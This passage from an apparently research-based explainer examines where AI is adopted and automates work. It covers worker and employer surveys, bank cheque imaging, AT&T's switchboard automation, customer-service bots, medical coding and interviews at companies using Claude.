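The clerical jobs are among the most standardised office work, and people in them use AI far less than forecast. Tasks show the same pattern. Of the people who check documents for accuracy or compliance, 8% use AI for it, against a predicted 28%. Of those who resolve personnel or operational problems, 40% use AI for it, against a predicted 17%. These tasks resemble the two halves of an accounts clerk's job, matching invoices and settling disputes, and people use AI more for the irregular half. However, managers probably do much of the problem-solving in the survey and clerks much of the checking.

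Some of the gaps are less meaningful than they look. The line apparently can't predict more than 61% for any occupation, so it would underestimate chief executives and many computing jobs. Some occupations may have had as few as 20 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about 22 points either way. That might explain odd results such as the one for construction equipment operators. The clerical gaps are harder to dismiss because they are large and all in the same direction.

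To explain the gaps, Bick and colleagues suppose that a worker uses AI for a task when

gain from AI ≥ barriers in the task + barriers for the worker + barriers for that worker on that task

They suggest that both task barriers and worker barriers may be high for clerks. Standardised workflows leave little room for a new tool, compliance rules apply, and employers may not allow confidential records in a chatbot. In a separate summary, Bick and colleagues also point to the consequences of errors in work with sensitive records. Clerks may also have weaker computer skills and less reason to work faster, since a receptionist, for example, has to stay at the desk even after finishing early.

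Bick and colleagues infer from the kinds of occupation involved that workers who use AI more than predicted tend to decide for themselves how to do their jobs. Autonomy and pay are plausible explanations for the higher use, since a repairer can look up a fault in a chatbot without asking anyone, and someone who is paid by results benefits directly from the time saved. However, the survey did not measure autonomy, and it has no data on employers' rules or most of the other barriers to AI use.

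Bick and colleagues found evidence that people learn from experience. Users who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Workers are also more likely to use AI for a task if their other tasks are ones that many people use it for. When AI use on those other tasks is 10 percentage points higher, use on the task itself is 5 to 7 points higher. For this estimate, the researchers assume that keen users don't end up with different tasks from everyone else in the same broad occupational group.

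If that is right, it may explain part of the clerical gap. A medical secretary who spends most of the day on the phone and at the front desk has few chances to learn what AI is good for, and so may not try it on paperwork. Low use could then result more from the rest of the job than from how well the paperwork suits AI.

### Abstract work, education and a say in decisions

Henseke measured some job characteristics that Bick and colleagues had to infer. In the European survey, workers report how monotonous and repetitive their tasks are, how much difficult problem-solving they do, how much control they have over their own work and how much influence they have on wider decisions. Henseke tested which of these make workers in exposed occupations more likely to use AI.

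The measure of exposure comes from *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), which rated tasks reported by British workers. Henseke used a version of it based on an OECD survey of adult skills. Comparing employees in the same broad occupation, the table shows how much each characteristic strengthens the link between exposure and AI use, in percentage points of use per standard deviation of exposure.

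| Characteristic | Tested alone | Tested with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Higher education | +3.8 | +2.7 |
| Training in the past year | +4.0 | +2.7 (not significant) |
| More abstract tasks | +3.1 | +1.9 |
| More routine tasks | −0.7 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) |
| More control over the order, method and speed of work | +1.7 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| More say in workplace decisions | +2.5 | +1.6 |
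| Workplace with more than 100 people | +2.4 | +1.2 (not significant) |
| Being a man | +3.7 | +3.1 |

Abstract tasks, education and a say in decisions still matter when Henseke tests all the characteristics together, while routineness doesn't matter in either test. This refines the American account of autonomy. With the other characteristics held constant, workers whose employer consults them about objectives and working methods are more likely to use AI when their jobs are exposed to it, but the same is not clearly true of workers who can choose the order and speed of their own tasks.

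Henseke's result for routine tasks concerns whether routineness changes the link between exposure and use, not whether people in routine jobs use AI less. The measure also reflects how repetitive and monotonous work feels, so it is a weak guide to how much the inputs vary or whether anyone could write down the rules. Henseke had reasons to expect an effect in either direction. Language models might easily take over short, repetitive tasks, but older software may already have done so, and workers who have to follow set procedures have little chance to experiment. These effects could cancel each other out.

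The question about AI may also have favoured abstract work, because it asked about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" and gave examples such as ChatGPT. A clerk whose software reads invoices could reasonably have answered no.

Other surveys that measure job complexity or pay find the same concentration in skilled work. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees in the second half of 2024. About 64% used AI tools, but only 20% used them often. Henseke reports that education and job complexity were the strongest individual predictors of use in that study. ZEW, one of the research institutes involved, says in its press release *Employees Use AI* that just under a third of employees without formal qualifications use AI, compared with almost 80% of those with a degree or an advanced vocational qualification.

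Henseke, Davies and colleagues found in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that about a fifth of British workers used AI software in late 2023 and the first half of 2024, including almost half of the best-paid tenth. Robots or other automated machinery were used by 11% of workers, some of whom also used AI, and this share hardly varied with pay. Workers in lower-paid jobs were therefore more likely to use automated machinery than AI software, though the survey's broad definition of robots will have included a good deal of ordinary factory equipment.

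Korea fits this pattern less neatly, because AI use there is highest in professional, managerial and office jobs, so office workers as a group are not behind. The Korean office category may be wider than the clerical jobs that stand out in the American survey.

### Why worker surveys may miss automation

A worker survey can record less AI use in an occupation when AI takes over more of its work. Suppose 100 clerks at 100 firms match invoices, and 40 of the firms install a system that does the matching without a clerk. Those 40 clerks no longer do the task, so they don't report it in the survey. If six of the other 60 ask a chatbot for help, the survey's adoption rate is 10%, although AI has replaced the clerk at 40% of the firms. If the 40 firms had instead given their clerks an AI assistant, replacing nobody, and the same six others had used a chatbot, the rate would have been 46%.

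Bick and colleagues' data could also reveal such a change because they record how many people do each task. These shares were almost the same in every round, with correlations of about 0.98. But the rounds span only nine months, and a correlation across 332 groups of tasks could easily stay that high even if fewer people did one clerical task. Clerks who lost their jobs or moved to another occupation would also no longer be counted as clerks.

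Clerks may also lack permission to use the tools that their employer is using to replace their tasks. A bank can forbid tellers to put customers' details into a chatbot while its own system processes the same details. Danish surveys of 11 highly exposed occupations by Humlum and Vestergaard, summarised by Henseke, found that employers' restrictions were a leading reason for not using AI, and that employers' encouragement raised use substantially. In Germany, only about a third of AI users said that their employer had introduced their main tool, so most users chose it themselves, which people in tightly controlled jobs have less freedom to do.

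Workers sometimes use AI without knowing it. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because people may not count writing suggestions that appear automatically. Workers may also not count AI that directs them, such as an algorithm that sets a warehouse worker's route. An earlier Danish survey that Henseke cites found that AI was associated with rising skills in highly skilled occupations, but with a tighter pace and less autonomy where it gave workers their instructions.

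The European survey also asked workers whether technology had removed some of their tasks, which comes closer to measuring automation, and about 24% said it had. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say so, but also 10 points more likely to say that technology had created new tasks. Henseke suspected that people in jobs that were already changing might take up AI sooner, and so compared groups of occupations across countries. The link between AI use and lost tasks disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between occupations. The question covers all technology, and the interviews took place only about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, so the result is weak evidence about automation since then.

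In the 2017 British survey, workers at firms that had introduced new technology in the previous five years were nearly 20% more likely to report job cuts in their line of work. By 2024 this link had almost disappeared. Henseke and colleagues suggest that firms may have been using technology more to help staff than to replace them, but Brexit, the pandemic and labour shortages also occurred in the five years before the 2024 survey. New technology in the survey included any software or computerised equipment, most of which was not AI.

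### What employers expect to automate

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers about their firms between November 2024 and April 2025 for *Beliefs about Bots*. The final sample had 1,736 respondents, and the typical firm had nine employees. Tax advisory firms are useful for comparing standardised and variable work because the same office does both. Payroll, for example, is highly standardised, while advice on passing on a family business varies with every client.

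Respondents first estimated how much of the core work in four occupations technology could already automate. The researchers then randomly divided them into four equal groups. One group saw only its own estimates again. The others also saw official figures for the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones, or all four. The research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency calculates these figures as the share of an occupation's core tasks that a computer or machine could do entirely by itself. Everyone then gave a new estimate and answered questions about their plans.

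| Occupation | Official share automatable | Respondents who first guessed lower | Average rise after seeing all four figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 94% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 98% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89% | 9.3 points |

Employers already ranked the occupations in much the same order as the official figures, with clerks first. They also changed their views most about clerks and assistants, although this comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers showed them a higher figure for clerks and nobody could guess above 100%. But Brüll and colleagues also estimated how strongly employers gave up their earlier views when they saw new information, and found that they did so most for clerks and assistants and hardly at all for tax advisers.

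The information also raised the share of employers who thought AI and other software could automate certain tasks. The increase was four to five percentage points for tax filing and payroll, and smaller and less certain for tax consulting, succession planning and international tax advice. Employers' expectations therefore match the forecast that standardised tasks will be automated before advisory work. These employers are professionals judging their own field, so their views are better evidence than a general opinion poll, but they are still forecasts.

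Learning that clerks' work was more automatable had no measurable effect on how many people firms expected to hire or dismiss over the next three years. The researchers also matched respondents to job advertisements and found no change in vacancies. The firms' stated plans may not be very reliable, because firms in the control group expected to dismiss 23% of their staff and hire only 14%, which is odd in a field with more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk.

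Employers raised their forecasts of revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points and profit growth by 2.6 relative to the control group, but wage growth by only 0.3. They expected the largest gain in revenue per hour from tax clerks, at 7.3 points, compared with 3.6 from tax advisers. Brüll and colleagues attribute this to the official fee schedule, which fixes many prices. A firm that saves time on bookkeeping can't charge more for it, but its clerks can serve more clients.

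### Why firms still hire people for automatable work

Demand for tax clerks is hard to reconcile with any forecast based on technical feasibility. Accounting software could already do bookkeeping, payroll and sales tax returns before generative AI existed, yet German firms compete for clerks. If standardisation alone determined which work is automated, the occupation should have been shrinking for years.

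In their written answers, employers often said that tax advice is a people business, because clients want someone to explain things to them and keep their affairs confidential. Some clients also bring a year's receipts in a shoebox and leave the firm to sort them. The rules of bookkeeping are standardised, but the inputs aren't, and the official score counts only whether technology can do each listed task. On this reading, the unsorted receipts support the prediction, because the variable part of the work keeps the clerk in the job. The demand for personal contact fits the prediction less well, since a client may want a human being even for a completely regular tax return.

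Brüll and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Dengler and Matthes, which found that German occupations with a higher share of automatable tasks had slower employment growth on average, though some highly automatable occupations still grew.

By contrast, a German study of AI specifically, Gathmann and colleagues (2024), found that AI reduced demand for abstract tasks, such as gathering information, and raised it for "high-level routine" tasks, such as monitoring processes. If AI does the abstract part of a job and a person monitors it, the person's work becomes more routine. That would mean AI is automating less standardised work first, at least in part.

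### What firms say they use

Business surveys count a firm as using AI no matter who in the firm uses it. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to official figures that Henseke reports. In Britain, about 15% of all businesses and 68% of large companies had adopted at least one AI technology by 2022, as Henseke and colleagues note. The difference by size fits the cost model, in which only large firms do enough of a task to justify the cost of their own system.

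TinyFish's newsletter *the exception economy* cites a US Census Bureau working paper in which nearly 65% of AI-using firms limited generative AI to three or fewer categories of workers' tasks, and only 4% used it across the board. These figures are second-hand. They also don't show whether firms started with their most standardised work or their most varied, so they aren't direct evidence for or against the forecast.

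Surveys of workers and firms can give very different estimates of AI use. In Germany, 64% of employees said they used AI at work, while other surveys found AI in 10% to 25% of establishments. Arntz and colleagues attribute the gap to employees who use free or cheap tools on their own initiative. Firm surveys therefore miss a lot of use, and worker surveys can miss automation.

Surveys of workers and firms agree more closely about where AI is used. Henseke compared the share of workers who use AI with the share of firms that do, across 303 combinations of country and industry, and found a correlation of 0.86. If firms in some industries had been automating a lot of work that their staff never saw, the two measures should have diverged there. In 2024 they mostly didn't, which suggests that hidden automation was not common enough to show up in comparisons between industries. It could still have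 been common within them. For example, a retailer might give its analysts an AI assistant and automate its clerks' data entry, and both surveys would record an industry that uses AI.

Employers in the German tax survey rank clerks' work as the easiest to automate, while American clerks use AI much less than their exposure suggests. One explanation is that AI is already doing clerks' tasks without their involvement. Another is that people still do much of the clerical work because of paper records, privacy rules and clients who prefer people. The German survey supports the second explanation, at least among small employers. The tax firms were still trying to hire clerks, and more than two thirds of those with up to three employees never used generative AI, compared with 39% of those with more than 11.

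## Histories of automation in particular workplaces

An observer who follows the same tasks in one workplace before and after a new system arrives can answer questions that surveys leave open. Such histories are good evidence of the order in which a firm automates tasks and of what holds it back, but poor evidence of how common that order is, because researchers pick workplaces where something interesting happened and firms publicise their successes. Two of the best-documented cases predate modern AI.

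### Cheques and exceptions at a large bank

*Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) follows two departments of Cabot Bank, one of the 20 largest banks in the United States. Since the 1950s, banks had printed account numbers in magnetic ink so that machines could sort cheques, but in the early 1990s people still did most of the other processing. Operators downstairs removed staples, turned the cheques to face the same way, keyed in the amounts and compared the total with the customer's deposit slip. They sent about 3% of cheques upstairs as exceptions, such as overdrafts, stop-payment orders, suspected fraud and amounts large enough to need a signature check.

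In 1994 Cabot began photographing every cheque and using software to read the amounts. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) describes how this split the work.

| Task | Who did it after imaging |
|---|---|
| Sorting cheques | Machines, as before |
| Removing staples and facing cheques the same way | People, on the lowest pay in either department |
| Reading the amount | Software for about 57% of cheques by 1999, and people for the rest |
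| Comparing the total with the deposit slip | Software |
| Finding out why a total was wrong | People |
| Deciding what to do about an exception | People |

Most of this fits the prediction. Software compared the totals, which is the same operation every time, and people investigated the ones that disagreed. The exception is removing staples, which is about as simple and repetitive as office work gets. People kept that task while software took over more than half of the reading, including some handwritten amounts. Thousands of customers write numbers differently, so in this case a firm automated variable work before standardised work.

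Autor and colleagues explain that nobody could program a machine to see and handle cheques well enough to remove their staples, whereas the amount already appeared in a computer image. They expected paper-handling jobs to shrink once regulators let banks exchange images instead of paper cheques. Congress passed a law allowing this in 2003, so banks could do away with the paper and never needed a machine to handle it.

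Upstairs, each clerk dealt with one type of exception. If a customer short of cash wrote several cheques and then stopped them, three clerks could end up looking for the same piece of paper. Because none of them saw all the exceptions on the account, the bank might wrongly charge the customer both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee. Before imaging arrived, managers asked the staff what annoyed them about the work. Staff wanted one person to handle every exception on an account, and the bank agreed, although each clerk needed 80 hours of training.

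Upstairs, where Cabot handled exceptions, reassigning tasks cut the number of people needed for 65,000 exceptions a day from 650 to 530 before any new technology was in use. Within a year of the introduction of imaging, the number fell again to 470, so most of the saving on exceptions came from the reassignment. Imaging removed 11% of the remaining jobs upstairs. Downstairs, where regular cheques were processed, the number of workers per million cheques fell by 21%, from 67 to 53. The new technology saved a larger share of labour on regular cheques, as the prediction implies, though the 21% isn't purely its effect because Cabot had also divided the downstairs work into narrower jobs.

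Exceptions also occupied most of the staff. If the downstairs figures refer to a day's cheques, one worker processed about 19,000 a day, while a clerk upstairs settled about 140 exceptions. An exception therefore took well over 100 times as much labour as a regular cheque. A bank that automated the processing of every regular cheque would still have needed its exceptions department, the larger of the two.

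Nobody lost a job in either department at the time, because the bank was growing and many clerks quit each year. Almost all of the 180 posts that disappeared upstairs had belonged to people with no more than a high school education, and the bank began recruiting people with some college education for the broader jobs. Some other banks installed the same imaging and kept their exceptions jobs narrow, so the technology did not determine Cabot's choice.

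### Why AT&T took so long to replace operators

Cabot changed its cheque processing within a few years, but AT&T, the largest US firm for most of the twentieth century, took far longer to automate a narrower task. A telephone operator asked the caller for a number and plugged a cord into the matching socket. The steps were the same each time, and operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, so the potential saving was very large. Inventors had developed mechanical switches by the end of the 1880s. Yet AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and did not replace its last switchboard operators until 1978, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024).

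In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) give two main reasons why AT&T was slow to automate telephone switching, one of which is that nearly every other part of the business depended on the operators. AT&T could start only after it had adapted the switches and the company to each other. Dialling, for instance, moves part of the operator's job to the caller, who needs a new telephone and a number to dial. The company also needs another way to record what each call costs.

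The second reason is scale. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved or service areas grew. Size probably mattered because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. Among n subscribers there are n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or 4,950 for a town with 100 telephones and about 50 million for a city with 10,000. In a small town one operator could reach every socket while seated. In a large city a call often had to pass from one switchboard to another, so two operators worked on it. Automation in a large city therefore saved more labour on each call, and there were more calls.

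The telephone case counts against any forecast based on standardisation alone, since few tasks have been more uniform. It fits the cost model, in which volume determines when a system pays for itself. It also fits Demirer and colleagues' theory that a step is hard to automate when the steps around it still need people. Operators handled irregular calls the longest. Customers began to dial their own long-distance calls only in the 1950s, and could still ask an operator for help after that.

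Telephone operators' work was standardised, but they did not move easily to other jobs. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross compared US cities that switched to dialling at different times. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as young women before it, because clerical and service work grew. Women who were already operators when their city switched were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work a decade later.

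### Customer service with language models

A firm can have a language model serving customers within weeks, and nobody needs a new telephone to use it. Companies have therefore announced results early, and most published figures come from the companies themselves.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. The assistant dealt with refunds, returns, cancellations and questions about payments, and customers could still ask for a person. Klarna said it did the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers now finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

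If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. Either most of the earlier 11 minutes must have been waiting, or agents must have handled several customers at once. Chats that take three minutes of an agent's attention are probably simple, so the claim fits the prediction. It is unclear from the claim how many of these customers would have contacted an agent without the assistant.

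In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept its AI assistant, although many reports treated the hiring as a retreat from AI, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 agents. The firm had reversed its plans only for the chats that the assistant did not handle.

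In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 redundancies in customer service and said that a new voice bot had cut calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff stay.

The union had its own interest in the dispute, but the bank's reversal strongly supports the union's case, and so does the arithmetic. If each call took ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week would take about 333 hours, enough work for nine full-time staff. Even if the bank counted the calls correctly, each would have had to take nearly an hour for the bot to replace 45 people.

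Published "resolution rates" may overstate how many problems are solved. Intercom, whose support agent Fin answers customers for other firms, counts a query as resolved if the customer confirms it or leaves without asking for more help. By that definition, Fin resolved about two thirds of queries on average in late 2025, but some of the customers who left had presumably given up. At Alibaba, 38% of chats with human agents led to another contact about the same problem within three days. If Fin's customers came back as often, the share of problems solved would be about 42% rather than 67% (0.67 × 0.62).

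Independent researchers have mostly studied AI use, as in the two customer-support experiments. Firms publish announcements about automation, but they seldom report what kinds of query the AI resolved or how many customers contacted them again.

### Medical coding

After a patient leaves a US hospital or clinic, someone has to translate the notes into diagnosis and procedure codes for the insurer. Coders choose from more than 70,000 diagnosis codes, and hospitals use nearly 80,000 others for inpatient procedures. By Li and colleagues' measure, choosing one diagnosis from 70,000 equally likely codes has an entropy of 11.2, twice that of the zoologist's choice among 260 species. If the number of possible answers determines what AI can automate, medical coding should be among the last office tasks to be automated.

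Diagnosis codes are far from equally likely. If a radiology practice uses 200 codes for 90% of its diagnoses and any of the others for the remaining 10%, the entropy is about 6.2 nats, the same as for a choice among 500 equally likely codes. The variability of a coder's work therefore depends much more on the codes they see in a normal week than on the full list.

The number of codes in each record also matters. Suppose software gets any single code right 97% of the time and its errors are independent. A report that needs two codes will be entirely correct 94% of the time (0.97²), and a hospital record that needs 15 codes only 63% of the time (0.97¹⁵). These are some of the typical differences, in round figures:

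| | Radiology report | Inpatient hospital record |
|---|---|---|
| What a coder reads | A page or two | Sometimes hundreds of pages |
| Codes needed | A few | Often 10 or more |
| Pace of work | Dozens an hour | Two or three an hour |
| Usual role of software | Codes the clear reports alone and passes on the rest | Suggests codes for a coder to accept or reject |

An inpatient record also requires more judgement than an outpatient one. The coder has to decide which condition was the main reason for the stay, and the hospital's payment may depend on that decision. If the notes are ambiguous, the coder writes to the doctor to clarify. Under US rules, a coder may record a diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable" at the end of a hospital stay, but not after an outpatient visit.

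Published tests support the distinction between common and rare codes. Edin and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, retrained several systems on discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. With the current generation of diagnosis codes, the best system scored a little under 60% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong codes. The systems did badly on rare codes, but document length made little difference, which goes against the idea that inpatient records are hard to code mainly because they are long.

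Soroush and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave language models the official description of a code and asked for the code itself. GPT-4 did best, but it gave exactly the right diagnosis code only about a third of the time. The study tested the models' memory for codes, whereas a working product can look them up in a table. It also predates current models, which will do better.

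Firms have automated medical coding roughly in the order these differences suggest. Companies such as Fathom, Nym and CodaMetrix sell "autonomous coding", in which no coder sees the record, and they started with radiology, emergency departments and other high-volume outpatient work. They often advertise that software completes 80% or more of such records, but this figure comes from the vendors and covers only customers who chose to buy. For inpatient records, software still commonly proposes codes to a coder, which is AI use or at most partial automation. US government forecasters still expected employment of medical records specialists to grow faster than average over the decade to 2034.

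The history of medical coding supports part of the prediction. Complex classification did not protect coding from automation in narrow specialties, where volume is high and most cases fall under familiar codes. It has protected inpatient coding better, but inpatient coders also deal with long combinations of codes, unclear notes and expensive mistakes, and we can't tell from the industry's history how much each of these factors contributed.

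### What 58 companies automated

Anthropic published a study in November 2026 based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies, from law firms and manufacturers to young firms built around AI. The researchers work for Anthropic and all the companies are its customers, so firms that tried Claude and abandoned it are likely to be missing. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. Most of the reported benefits are the interviewees' own estimates. The interviews are most useful as evidence of how automation goes wrong.

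Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes a company whose managers imposed an AI tool for reviewing documents, hoping to double reviewers' output and cut the next year's hiring by more than 90%. Some reviewers then finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade people to take on twice the work and considered giving out gift cards. The task was apparently regular enough for the tool, and the obstacle was that staff had no reason to work faster.

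To automate an expert's work, a company often needs the expert to write the instructions, design the process and judge the results. One employee told the interviewers that cooperating with such a project would amount to building one's own coffin. Know-how may therefore go unrecorded because experts prefer not to share it, even when they could explain much of it, as well as because some of it is hard to put into words.

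Staff also automated tasks themselves. The researchers could classify about 100 programs built with AI by people, many of whom had jobs that involved no programming. A chemical plant quality inspector with no programming experience, for example, built a program to monitor filtration rates. About 80% of the programs automated tasks that someone had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, drafting meeting notes and chasing missing documents, and the other 20% replaced existing software.

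Most of these tasks are regular but too small to be worthwhile for a software supplier. Under the cost model, automation is worthwhile only above a minimum scale, which they don't reach. When the person who does a task can build the tool in an afternoon, that minimum nearly disappears, and small amounts of standardised work become worth automating too. Building a tool in-house works less well for tasks that every firm does the same way. An operations director at a large law firm planned to build a recruitment tracker, then found that ready-made ones cost $30 to $100 a month and needed no maintenance from the firm's own staff.

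Employees often keep such tools to themselves. Mark, an assistant at another law firm, drafted better letters with AI than his colleagues did, but refused to share his method even when two partners asked. According to Huxiu, an executive elsewhere complained that staff hid the time AI saved them so they could walk their dogs. Employers who ask staff how much work they have automated are therefore likely to get an underestimate.

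In the cases that interviewees valued most, the company had usually reorganised people's jobs as well. Project managers at a construction company used to phone each site every morning for news and write a daily report for clients. AI agents now do this, and the managers spend the time talking to clients about harder problems. At one law firm, AI writes the first draft of some documents, and junior and senior lawyers revise it together because the juniors would otherwise never learn to judge a draft. Reorganisation may not have caused the higher value, since firms may reorganise only around uses that already look promising.

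Both examples fit poorly with the simple prediction that AI is adopted where work is standardised. Site news differs every day and legal documents differ by client, yet AI took over gathering the news and drafting the documents. People kept the client conversations and the revision of drafts, where a mistake does the most harm or somebody has to take responsibility.

In other workplaces, firms did not use AI for a task it could do because of problems with the work connected to that task. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had nobody to support customers in those languages. An accountant's prototype for part of an audit was still not in active use months later because it depended on an outside supplier. AT&T had the same difficulty with its switches, although it had to rebuild a telephone network,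 while these firms needed only a few more people or a contract.

Two companies told the interviewers that automation had eliminated a position and put someone out of work, while about two thirds were hiring less because of AI. Nine had cut outside contracts, including customer service, software development and legal work, much of it done abroad. One financial firm let go of more than 100 overseas contractors. Replacing cheaper labour with AI saves less money, but a firm that sends work abroad usually has to write down what it wants and how it will judge the results, which is most of what an AI system needs. A contract is also easier to end than a job, and it is unclear from the interviews which reason mattered more.

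### Variable work first: Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic may be a clear case of a firm that automated varied work early, since programming and selling are not standardised work in any ordinary sense. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. The researchers followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new tools.

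Hours of agent time measure use rather than replacement, since ten agents can run at once and some of their work may be wasted. Hiring comes closer to showing replacement. Since March 2025, the share of entry-level people among new technical staff has fallen from nearly 30% to 9%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. Outside researchers quoted there questioned Anthropic's motives and framing, as the company was expected to go public soon. Anthropic also sells AI agents, so it has an interest in showing how much they do, and its staff are unusually good at using them.

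Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in agents' sessions come from waiting for a person. This account of the agents' limits is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the product. As in other cases, the time people need to check the work limits automation, even though this company has every reason to reduce it. Managers there now look for independence and judgement in new recruits more than for technical expertise.
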